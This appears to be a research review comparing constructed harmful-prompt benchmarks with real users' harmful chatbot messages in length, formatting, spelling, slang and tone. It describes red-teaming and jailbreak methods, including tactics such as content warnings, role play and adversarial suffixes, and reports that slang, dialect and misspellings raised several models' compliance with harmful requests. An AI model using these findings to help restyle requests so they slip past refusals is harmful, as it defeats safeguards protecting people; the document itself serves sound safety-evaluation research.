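# How constructed harmful prompts differ in style from real users' harmful messages

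## Where do harmful prompts come from?

A harmful prompt is a message that asks a chatbot for something its developer does not want it to provide, such as help with fraud or abuse aimed at a particular person. Companies and academic researchers use these prompts to train and test language models for safety. In training, they pair the prompts with acceptable replies, usually refusals, and adjust a model until it replies similarly. In testing, they send the prompts to a model and count how often it complies. Both require hundreds or thousands of examples, and since companies seldom publish what their customers type, researchers have mostly made the examples themselves.

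A *real-user prompt* is a message that someone sent to a deployed chatbot for their own purposes and that researchers later took from its logs. A *constructed prompt* is one made for training or testing by a crowdworker (a person paid to do small tasks online), a researcher or another language model. Here are four invented versions of a request for a fake doctor's note to cover two days off work.

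| Writer | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Real user | "can u do a drs note for mon n tues, stomach bug or whatever, boss wants it by 5. same layout as this", followed by the pasted text of an old note |
| Crowdworker | "What's a good illness to fake so I can get out of work?" |
| Researcher | "Write a forged doctor's note excusing an employee from two days of work" |
| Language model | "Provide a step-by-step guide to creating a convincing fake medical certificate to deceive an employer without getting caught" |

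Each way of producing harmful prompts pushes their wording in a certain direction. For example, a real user who wants a false note has a deadline and an old note to copy, and never mentions that the new one is false. A crowdworker is paid for getting a bad reply and has no use for the note. A researcher names the offence so that nobody can mistake it, and a model fills its version with stock phrases about wrongdoing. These descriptions are exaggerated, since plenty of real users spell well and some crowdworkers are inventive.

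### How constructed prompts get made

The best-documented crowdworker prompts come from the AI company Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 US crowdworkers to "red team" an AI assistant, or deliberately attack it to find its faults. The workers tried to make the assistant say harmful things in open-ended conversations. The researchers asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack, and each worker typed a short plan before starting. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

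That arrangement rewards speed. Some workers reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one target after another and changing only the target and the term's first letter. About 80% of the 38,961 attacks came from roughly 50 people, so a few writers' habits strongly influence the whole set. Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although their models had trained partly on Python.

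Anthropic's larger HH-RLHF dataset also consists of crowdworkers' conversations. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that it contains 338,704 conversations from only 143 people. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and the dataset mixes ordinary requests for help with attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a study that uses all of it is not measuring harmful prompts alone.

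Researchers who write prompts themselves usually work from a specification. For *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful requests, the team had the language model GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary. Several team members then wrote requests by hand, guided by the summary. They made several passes to remove or alter "dual-intent" requests, which many people would have an innocent reason to make. A request for an encryption function, for example, could come from a security developer or someone writing ransomware.

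This rule makes sense for a test, because a model shouldn't get credit for refusing an innocent request. It also removes the ambiguity that a real user might leave in, by accident or on purpose. *HarmBench* comes closer to ordinary use in its 100 "contextual" requests, which include a passage of background text. But its 200 standard requests follow the pattern of earlier benchmarks and keep some of their style.

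*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, one of those earlier benchmarks, which has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful statements. The researchers wrote 50 instructions and 100 statements. In each round they showed five random examples to an "uncensored" version of the open model Vicuna and had it generate ten more. At that rate 500 instructions take at least 50 rounds, all starting from the same 50 seeds, and the resulting instructions repeat their phrasing. The researchers wanted requests that models would refuse when asked directly, so that they could test whether an automatically generated string of characters would overturn the refusal, and this did not require imitating users.

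A later method takes tactics from real users' messages but not their wording. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers searched two public chat logs for jailbreaks, messages phrased to get round a model's safety training. After automatic harm filtering, they kept about 16,850 prompts. GPT-4 reduced each one to its plain request and a list of tactics, such as opening with a content warning or hiding the request in humour. After the team grouped duplicates, 5,688 distinct tactics remained.

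For the dataset WildJailbreak, GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests from scratch. GPT-4 and a second model, Mixtral, rewrote these with two to seven randomly chosen tactics each, which gave another 82,728 harmful prompts. The dataset also includes similar numbers of harmless look-alikes. Despite the dataset's name, models wrote every prompt in it, and only the individual tactics came from people.

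*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to train a safety filter. The training data contain about 32,000 harmful prompts written by models, 2,130 from crowdworker datasets and 944 from real-user logs. Real users supplied under 3% of the harmful prompts.

All of these datasets date from 2022 to 2024, several generations of models ago, but they are still in use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained and tested attack detectors on a collection that includes AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) took part of its training data from HH-RLHF and tested on AdvBench.

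### Logs of real users

Two logs from 2023 and 2024 supply most of the real-user prompts in this literature. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a free website where visitors could try 25 models or compare two side by side. Zheng and colleagues warn that most of the visitors were hobbyists and researchers, and that some near-identical messages probably came from scripts. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) still relies on this log, but describes its conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe the models. Some of the harmful prompts in the log are therefore amateur red teaming rather than ordinary use.

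*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded and released. The largest groups of users connected from the United States, Russia and China, and creative or assisted writing was the main use in a sample of the English conversations. Some of the harmful messages were copied. Seven jailbreak texts that circulated online appear 9,845 times in total, and just 211 users sent 3,903 copies of one of them.

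WildChat has since grown to 4.8 million conversations and runs to July 2025. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had made public through share links. They argue that people may behave better than usual when they know in advance that researchers will read their messages, and that using conversations shared after the fact avoids this. Shared conversations have a different bias, since people choose what to share and few would publish a conversation that incriminates them. *sharetrawl*, a 2026 extension, has 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms.

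Companies hold far better records, but outsiders mostly see summaries. For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Anthropic ran its Clio tool on 249,834 conversations from its Claude.ai chatbot. Clio summarizes each conversation and groups the results, which helps show what people do but is little help in studying stylistic details such as spelling.

Harmful messages make up a small part of most of these logs, though the figures measure different things. Each figure relies on automatic detection, either by OpenAI's moderation service alone or combined with Detoxify, an open toxicity detector.

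| Log | Period | What the tools flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng and colleagues) | April–August 2023 | 5% of conversations (OpenAI) |
| WildChat (Zhao and colleagues) | April 2023–May 2024 | 6.05% of user messages (OpenAI); 10.46% (either tool) |
| ShareChat (Yan and colleagues) | April 2023–October 2025 | 2.9% of user messages (OpenAI) |

The expanded WildChat is the exception. The tools flagged 1,543,476 of its 4,743,336 conversations, or about a third, according to *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, a copy of the dataset's documentation. That count covers whole conversations, including the chatbot's replies, so it should be higher than a count of single messages. Odd traffic may also contribute. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period and excludes everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid activity that was not really conversation. The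 open release omits the flagged conversations, and researchers who want them must apply for the restricted version.

"Flagged" is also only a rough measure of "harmful". Sexual content accounts for 88.51% of the user messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in the original WildChat. Without it, the flagged messages make up about 0.7% of all user messages. But Zheng and colleagues list the tool's categories as sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm, so it would probably not flag a request for a forged doctor's note.

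### Embeddings, classifiers and AUC

An *embedding* is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long, that a language model produces to represent a text. Similar texts have embeddings that lie close together. A common way to compare two embeddings u and v is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, counted two jailbreaks as different only if their similarity was below 0.75. Embeddings reflect subject as well as style, so two prompts about doctor's notes may lie close together even if one is full of slang and the other is formal.

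A *classifier* is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. A simple type, logistic regression, multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Most classifiers in AI safety predict whether a prompt is harmful, but a *source classifier* predicts which dataset a prompt came from. If it does better than guessing on prompts held back from training, the datasets differ in some way it can detect. This procedure is called a classifier two-sample test. The difference may be trivial, such as placeholders for removed names. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found these in 28.2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations and deleted them before training because they would have immediately revealed the source.

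*AUC* (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier ranks a random item of one class above a random item of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a classifier gives higher scores to prompts that seem model-written, and it scores two model-written prompts 0.9 and 0.6 and two real ones 0.7 and 0.2. The model-written prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. AUC avoids a problem with accuracy, which can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 1% of messages are harmful, a program that labels everything harmless is 99% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5. AUC also depends on the test data. Fomin's harm detector reached 0.996 on prompts from datasets used in its training and 0.912 on prompts from other datasets.

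### Four kinds of comparison

The most direct comparison is between real harmful prompts and constructed ones. If their topics match, the main remaining difference is their origin. Such comparisons are scarce. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, GPT-4 found an average of 6.26 jailbreak tactics per real-user prompt, compared with 1.77 per prompt in a set of 500 from HH-RLHF. But the real prompts had been filtered to keep those that drew a harmful reply from a test model, so the gap probably overstates how elaborate users' harmful messages are in general.

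Constructed harmful prompts are much easier to compare with ordinary traffic than with real harmful messages, because harmless text is plentiful. But the two groups then differ in both intent and origin. In Fomin's collection, six datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so any quirk that identifies one of those datasets also reveals whether its text is labelled malicious. A phrase that separates AdvBench from office emails might be typical of people with bad intentions, or only of AdvBench.

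Other studies compare one constructed set with another. For *HarmBench*, one researcher spent ten minutes on Google looking for answers to 20 requests from each of several benchmarks. The researcher could answer half of the AdvBench requests this way, but none of the contextual HarmBench requests. Results like this show that constructed prompts differ from one another, but they don't include real users' messages for comparison.

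The remaining comparison involves *user simulators*, language models prompted or trained to write the user's side of a conversation. Researchers compare their messages with those of real users on harmless tasks, where data are easy to get and the content can be held fixed to isolate the model's effect on wording. Applying the results to harmful prompts assumes that people write in much the same way when they want something they should not have. The choice of real users also matters. Suh and Chang trained simulators on different logs, and a classifier identified each simulator's training log with accuracy well above chance.

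## How do they differ in length, formatting and pasted text?

Most real users' messages are short, but a few contain an entire document, which raises the average length above that of most one-line harmful requests written for benchmarks. Length varies less within a constructed set than among real messages, but it differs a great deal from one set to another.

Studies usually measure length in tokens, the short words and parts of longer words that a language model splits text into. In English, 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Models split text differently, so token counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

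### Constructed prompts have no typical length

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, counted the tokens in the constructed prompts they used to test a defence against harmful replies.

| Set | Prompts | Shortest | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct harmful requests | 400 | 6 | 17 | 17.9 | 39 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful jailbreaks | 2,000 | 18 | 126 | 142.0 | 614 |
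| WildJailbreak, harmless look-alikes | 210 | 14 | 157 | 191.2 | 601 |

A HarmBench request is typically a single sentence stating what the writer wants. WildJailbreak prompts are longer because each jailbreak tactic adds text. The dataset's harmless look-alikes are even longer than its harmful prompts, so length isn't a sign of harm there.

Length alone can often distinguish HarmBench prompts from harmful WildJailbreak prompts. A rule that labels every prompt of more than 39 tokens "WildJailbreak" and every other prompt "HarmBench" would classify all 400 HarmBench prompts correctly, because none is longer than 39 tokens. It would also classify over half of the WildJailbreak prompts correctly, since half of them have 126 tokens or more.

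By the same figures, length alone separates WildJailbreak from HarmBench with an AUC of at least 0.75. Half of the WildJailbreak prompts are longer than every HarmBench prompt, and each of the rest has at least 18 tokens, which makes it longer than at least half of HarmBench. The chance that a random WildJailbreak prompt is longer than a random HarmBench prompt is therefore at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, and probably much higher. Both sets are constructed, so a source classifier that separates real prompts from constructed ones this well may be detecting only a difference in length between real users' messages and one particular benchmark.

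The measured length of a benchmark's prompts can depend on whether background passages are counted. Fomin describes a set of 400 HarmBench prompts as including contextual requests, which come with such passages. If Saglam and Kalogerias used the same 400, they probably left the passages out of their count, since these would hardly fit into 39 tokens.

Other constructed sets also vary in length. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) took 250 requests from five benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench. They average 16 tokens, but the paper had first excluded any request over 64 tokens. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) measured five safety datasets in characters. The median was between 55 and 136 characters in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate, but over 700 in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard.

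*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality* suggests that the longer prompts test models in more realistic situations. That is doubtful for WildGuardMix, where some of the length comes from added jailbreak tactics, which can make a prompt longer without making it more like what a user would send.

### Most real messages are short, but a few are enormous

Zhao and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both counted tokens with the tokenizer of the open model Llama 2, so their figures can be compared in one table. Most of the prompts are harmless, but HH-RLHF's average includes prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour.

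| Collection | Who wrote the prompts | Mean tokens | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 18.9 | Not given |
| Alpaca | A language model | 19.7 | 15.2 |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced contributors | 33.4 | 69.9 |
| Dolly | Experts | 110.3 | 261.1 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Real users | 69.8 | 143.5 |
| ShareGPT | Real users who shared their chats | 94.5 | 626.4 |
| WildChat | Real users | 295.6 | 1,609.2 |

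The standard deviation, which measures how widely the lengths spread around the mean, is more than five times the mean for WildChat. Since no message can have fewer than zero tokens, a spread that large requires a small number of extremely long messages, with most of the others well below 296 tokens. Alpaca's prompts vary far less in length. Dolly is an exception among the constructed sets because its prompts are longer on average than those in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

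Neither paper's comparison includes medians, which would be more informative. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study of what users think during real conversations with chatbots, reports a median of 13 tokens per user message, compared with 17 for HarmBench. Message length stayed roughly stable throughout a conversation, so brief follow-ups alone do not explain the low figure. The typical user message may therefore be no longer than a typical benchmark request, even though user messages are many times longer on average.

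Prompt length also depends on the product. *Search Arena* (2025) found that prompts in the expanded WildChat were about ten times as long on average as those sent to chatbots with web search. It attributes the gap to users with a search tool asking more often for current information. Comparing a benchmark with "real users" could therefore give very different results depending on which log is used.

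### Are real harmful messages longer than ordinary ones?

Zhao et al. and Zheng et al. both measured the length of users' messages and identified harmful ones, but neither reported length separately for the harmful messages. There are therefore no published medians or ranges for the harmful messages in either log to compare with those for HarmBench.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) come closest to answering this question in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They pooled over two million conversations from six collections and analysed a sample of 103,981. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if automatic detectors scored both the user's and the chatbot's text as toxic, even if the user had not tried to trick the chatbot. Users' text was slightly longer in these conversations than in normal ones (Cliff's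 delta = 0.20).

Cliff's delta is the chance that a random item from one group is higher than a random item from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. A value of 0.20 corresponds to an AUC of 0.60, which is not much better than guessing. The difference was even smaller for conversations in which only the user was toxic.

The origin of the data mattered more. Creo and colleagues included conversations from two red-teaming contests held at successive DEF CON hacker conferences. Conversation length differed between the two contests with an absolute delta of 0.45, or an AUC of about 0.73.

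These results suggest that real harmful messages are not dramatically longer than harmless ones, but the sample does not mirror ordinary traffic. Creo and colleagues aimed to draw equally from all six collections, so the contests and Open Assistant count for far more than they normally would. Politely worded harmful requests would also probably count as normal.

Jailbreaks that people share online are much longer. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 of them for *Do Anything Now* from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. These jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as ordinary prompts from the same places. Among the 11 largest families of similar jailbreaks, the average ranged from 328 to 1,122 tokens. Jailbreaks also grew longer during 2023, with three peaks in length, all in months when OpenAI updated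 ChatGPT.

WildJailbreak's model-written jailbreaks average 142 tokens, about a quarter of that. This comparison is rough and probably exaggerates the gap between real and constructed jailbreaks, because Shen and colleagues collected prompts that people had chosen to publish, many of them reusable templates, rather than messages from chat logs. Users do paste such templates into chatbots, and WildChat contains copies of them, but many harmful messages use no template. Even the ordinary prompts that Shen and colleagues collected average about 370 tokens, far more than the typical message in *ThoughtTrace*.

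Constructed prompts were also shorter than real messages in a comparison on health topics, though for different reasons. In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025) had GPT-3.5 write prompts meant to draw false claims about COVID-19, mpox and colloidal silver from a chatbot. They compared 96 of these with 96 harmless WildChat messages containing related keywords. The model-written prompts averaged 938 in length and the real messages 2,556. The unit is probably characters, since the model-written prompts averaged only 10 punctuation marks.

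The generated prompts also barely varied in mean length across the three topics (925, 940 and 950), while the means for real messages ranged from 1,311 for mpox to 3,766 for COVID-19. However, a keyword search favours long texts, because they have more chances to mention COVID-19 in passing. Phrases such as "music preferences" and "supply chains" stood out in the WildChat sample, so some of those messages probably weren't health questions. Because the study compares constructed harmful prompts with real harmless ones, it cannot show how long real requests for health misinformation are.

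In *TOXICCHAT*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested toxicity detectors on 10,166 real messages to the Vicuna chatbot, about 7% of them toxic. Measuring the lengths of those roughly 720 toxic messages and comparing them with the lengths of a benchmark's prompts could give a better answer. The comparison would cover only opening messages, and the researchers had already removed text they considered noisy or uninformative.

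### Pasted text, fragments and follow-ups

A user who wants a fake doctor's note might type 20 words and paste in an old 200-word note. The message is then 220 words long, but its length is a poor guide to how the person writes. Constructed requests usually contain only the part that someone would type.

Long real messages often look like this, although nobody seems to have measured how much of WildChat's text users pasted. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) found conversations in which the first message alone reached the model's limit of 8,192 tokens. The paper suggests that these users wanted a text summarised or some code analysed, but that is a guess based on length.

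Software can add text too. *RealSWE* (2026) examined logs of developers working with coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software. More than half of the prompts recorded as the user's turn were not the user's own writing. An agent wrote 542 of them, nearly all of which were plans from Claude Code, and a tool had wrapped extra text around another 273. The researchers removed both kinds, leaving 718 prompts.

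That made sense for a study of how developers write. The choice is harder for a safety test, because the model has to respond to everything it receives, including text that no person typed.

Some constructed sets do include pasted text. *LongSafety* (2025) has 1,543 samples with an average length of 5,424 words. Each one combines a long text from the internet with a short instruction that poses a safety risk, and the researchers tested the instruction both before and after the text. Most real messages are too short to contain a document of that kind. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), the harm is instead in the supplied text, and the task is innocent.

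Some real messages are only short fragments, which constructed sets rarely reproduce. The best figures come from harmless searches. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared 1,000 queries that real users sent to a Danish question-answering system with three model-written sets of the same size.

| Queries | Median words | Single word | Two or three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 5.5 | 8.8% | 18.5% |
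| Model-written keywords | 6.0 | 0.2% | 10.9% |
| Model-written questions | 14.0 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Model-written, chatty instructions | 19.0 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Only 21.0% of the real queries were well-formed sentences. The model-written keywords nearly matched the real queries' median length but included almost no single-word queries. A generator can therefore match the typical length and still miss the extremes. People probably type fuller sentences to a general chatbot than to a search tool, so these percentages may not carry over to harmful chatbot messages.

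Other fragments depend on earlier messages. "Same for tuesday" is a request for a second fake note only if the first one is already in the conversation. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users sometimes asked for more toxic content with a message as bland as "Tell me more". A benchmark of standalone requests leaves out such messages, and a filter that checks one message at a time would not flag them.

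Follow-ups are common. About 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. In the full ShareChat release, Yan and colleagues found a median of two turns for ChatGPT and Claude and one for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found a median of three exchanges for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in a selection of ShareChat conversations. Gemini's mean was 11.2, so a few very long conversations distort these averages too. None of these figures covers harmful conversations separately.

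Researchers can generate follow-up messages, but their length depends on the researchers' instructions. For example, *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulates users who continue a conversation about a sensitive request, and tells the simulator to write casually and usually keep to one to three sentences.

Another simulator wrote much more than real users did. In harmless customer-service conversations, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a median of 19 words of user text for real customers and 111 for simulated ones. The simulated customers also took a median of six turns, compared with three for real customers, and a quarter of the simulated conversations stopped at eight user turns because of a fixed limit. The study tested only one simulator, so it doesn't show whether others have the same problem, though *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also treats message length as something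 a simulator should match.

### Line breaks, lists and capitals

Researchers have studied formatting much less than length. Nobody appears to have published counts of line breaks, bulleted lists, capital letters or markdown in real and constructed harmful prompts. Markdown is the set of symbols, such as asterisks for bold text, that chatbots use to format their replies.

The closest measure of formatting and pasted text is a punctuation count. In the comparison by Hussain and colleagues, the real harmless messages averaged 87 punctuation marks and the model-written harmful prompts averaged 10. Length explains only part of this difference, because dividing average punctuation by average length gives about 3.4 marks per 100 characters for the real messages and 1.1 for the generated ones, if the lengths are in characters. Lists, links or pasted documents could account for the rest, but a total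 punctuation count doesn't show which.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) includes capitalisation and sentence fragments among 15 features of a user's writing style. Its categories include writing entirely in lowercase and capitalising at random. These features describe individual users so that a simulator can imitate them, but they don't measure how common each habit is.

Many real users want help with writing, and their requests can be formal, detailed and polished. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) pointed this out in its guidelines for annotators, who had to judge which prompts came from real people. It warned them against assuming that real prompts are lowercase fragments and constructed ones are tidy sentences. A manager who asks for a misleading reference letter, for example, may well write in neat paragraphs.

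Data cleaning can hide any differences in length and formatting. Before mapping the topics in LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters or longer than 1,536. That is reasonable for finding topics, but it removes one-word fragments and long pasted documents. A study of formatting would need the original messages, with their line breaks and capitals intact.

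## How do they differ in spelling, slang and tone?

Model-written prompts tend to have cleaner spelling and grammar than real messages, but almost all the evidence comes from harmless conversations. Nobody appears to have published typo or slang rates for the harmful messages in WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ToxicChat, or for crowdworkers' attacks. Some of the clean prose is deliberate, because benchmark designers ask for correct English and then test slang and misspellings separately.

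### What the measures count

Researchers usually count mistakes with a grammar checker, which flags any text that breaks its rules. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* and *Beyond Binary* (2024), a study of detecting model-written text, both used the checker LanguageTool.

An automatic error checker can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate usage. For example, "He sick today" follows the grammar of African American English, which often leaves out "is", but a checker built for standard English may count it as an error. Language models used as checkers may have the same bias, which *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits.

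Spell-checkers also mistake code and names for typos. *PromptSet* (2024) ran a spell-checker over prompts that programmers had written into their software, which flagged nearly 28,000 errors, many of them proper nouns or programming terms. The researchers dropped capitalised words and words with underscores, which left 16,989. Two of them then checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33–40% were real typos. At that rate, about one prompt in eight contains a typo.

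A single error count also combines different kinds of errors. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) separates spelling slips, phonetic guesses, wrong phrasing and an overly informal register. Someone still learning English might make the first three kinds of error, while a fluent speaker in a hurry might write "gonna" and hit a few wrong keys, and both could have the same total.

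Readability formulas are even cruder. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The invented message "I need a note for work. I was sick on Monday. My boss wants it today." has 16 words, 18 syllables and three sentences, so its reading grade is about −0.2. If the user leaves out the full stops, it becomes one 16-word sentence and the grade rises to 3.9, although the message is no more sophisticated.

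Lexical diversity measures how little a writer repeats words. The simplest measure, the type–token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number. It falls as a text gets longer, because common words like "the" recur. The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) reduces this problem by splitting the text into stretches, ending each one when the ratio drops to a fixed threshold, usually 0.72. The score is the average number of words per stretch. A user who sends the same request three times with small changes will get a low score, however large their vocabulary.

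Kendro and Maloney (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, compared texts from four ChatGPT models with texts from 240 people and found that the two groups differed on all six aspects of lexical diversity measured. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, were the least like people. Among the people, lexical diversity did not differ by education or by whether they were native speakers.

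Slang is the hardest of these features to count. A program can look for words from a list, but new slang won't be on it, and many slang words also have ordinary meanings. For example, "sick" probably isn't slang in a request for a doctor's note. *SimulatorArena* combines slang, contractions and emojis into one feature of its user profiles, so "can't" and laughing emojis both count towards it.

### Real and simulated users on harmless tasks

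*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* has the most complete comparison of spelling, slang and tone, though it does not cover harmful requests. It uses about 1,000 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the non-toxic part of WildChat. In each one, a real user spent at least four turns on a single task. The tasks cover 16 areas, including job applications, travel planning, computer hardware and mental health.

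GPT-4o-mini summarised what each user wanted in under 20 words, for example "create a resume for an accounts assistant position". A simulator then pursued the same goal in a new conversation with a chatbot. Three simulators were general models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3), and each played either "a human user" (the generic version) or a character suited to the task (the informed version). The fourth, UserLM, was trained on WildChat to write users' messages.

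The researchers counted words and turns, ran LanguageTool to find errors, and calculated Flesch–Kincaid and MTLD scores on all the user messages together.

| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Flesch–Kincaid grade | MTLD | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.01 | 150 | 11.36 | 59.0 | 9.17 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.01 | 418 | 6.82 | 112.4 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini, informed | 6.34 | 524 | 7.71 | 117.4 | 2.95 |
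| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.03 | 659 | 9.29 | 153.4 | 9.91 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 7.01 | 2,102 | 12.14 | 129.5 | 6.52 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.32 | 309 | 6.38 | 112.6 | 2.00 |
| Gemma 3, informed | 5.23 | 412 | 7.38 | 119.5 | 1.98 |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 90 | 10.10 | 21.4 | 10.77 |

The general models all wrote at least twice as much as real users, and the informed GPT-5.2 wrote 14 times as much. They also repeated themselves far less than real users did. UserLM, which was trained on real messages, overshot in the other direction, writing less than real users and repeating itself much more. Its messages were short partly because the researchers rejected any that weren't 3 to 25 words long.

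Six of the seven simulators wrote text that the readability formula rates as easier than the real messages. Missing full stops would raise the real messages' reading grade, as would any dense text users pasted in, so the difference doesn't show that real users write more elaborate prose.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made far fewer errors than real users, but the generic GPT-5.2 made slightly more. The prompt for all three models included a reminder that people make typos, punctuate imperfectly and are lazy about typing, along with a warning against overdoing it. The reminder evidently had a stronger effect on GPT-5.2.

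Message length may complicate this result. The paper's table labels the last column only as a rate, but the text describes counting errors. If the figures are errors per conversation, real users made about 6.1 errors per 100 words, UserLM made about 12, and the generic GPT-5.2 made only 1.5 because it wrote over four times as much as real users.

All the simulators also tended to make more errors in the subject areas where real users made more, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.73. They may be imitating how people write about each subject, but some of the agreement could come from the vocabulary of the task, because a checker flags product names and technical terms no matter who types them.

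### Clean prose can be a rule

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 requests, ten for each of 44 types of potentially unsafe content. After 30 minutes of training, nine graduate students and scholars adapted requests from ten older datasets or wrote new ones. Their guidelines asked for requests like those people would write in the real world, varied in theme and length. They also required correct grammar and imperative sentences, such as "Write a fake doctor's note."

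The researchers put every basic request in the same form to separate content from style. They could then change one feature at a time and see whether the model's answer changed. They made 20 altered versions of the whole set, 8,800 prompts in all. Six versions change the writing style: questions, slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role play and misspellings. The others use persuasion, codes or translation.

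GPT-4 wrote all six style versions, prompted with a few examples. The slang and misspellings in *SORRY-Bench* are therefore a model's imitation of how people write, and the benchmark can't be used to estimate how often real users write that way.

Other datasets follow a similar pattern. Xie and colleagues point out that every AdvBench prompt is an imperative. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) lists "in youth slang" and "making grammatical or spelling mistakes" as attack styles. This is useful for testing, but it classes bad spelling as an attack style when many users just type that way.

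Clean English is also common outside safety datasets. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* that language-model benchmarks often use it. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, similarly criticize widely used training conversations for being well punctuated and having too little lowercase typing, dialect and non-native phrasing.

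Xie and colleagues tested eight models on the altered requests in 2024. The fulfilment rate is the share of requests that a model substantially helps with. The basic rates are high partly because some categories, such as legal advice, are ones that most models answer.

| Model | Basic requests fulfilled | Change with slang (points) | Change with misspellings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +12 | +5 |
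| GPT-3.5 | 16% | +3 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | +5 | +8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | +9 | +1 |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | −4 | +12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | −4 | −2 |
| Mistral 7B | 67% | −11 | +2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 0 | +1 |

Slang made four models more compliant and three less. Misspellings mostly increased compliance, but several of the changes are only one or two percentage points, which is fewer than ten of the 440 requests. These could easily be chance, since the models' answers vary from one run to the next.

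These models are now old, but slang still affects a much newer one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested all 20 styles on 17 systems. Slang raised GPT-5.5's fulfilment rate more than any other style, from 17.0% to 26.1%, or about 40 more requests out of 440.

Typos can make a model either more or less likely to refuse. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added typos to HarmBench prompts, and 27 of 294 refusal decisions changed, 15 towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. Dialect can also make refusal less likely. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the chance of refusal on political prompts fell from 8.2% to almost zero when the instruction was in dialect.

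### Politeness and stated motives

People are less polite to chatbots than to each other. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar than messages to language-model assistants. A generator that learns from customer-service transcripts between people could therefore write more politely than real chatbot users do, even if it copies the transcripts perfectly.

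Models playing customers are also more polite than real customers. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found that real customers were more direct and emotional, and often confrontational when the service had failed them, while simulated customers stayed courteous and controlled.

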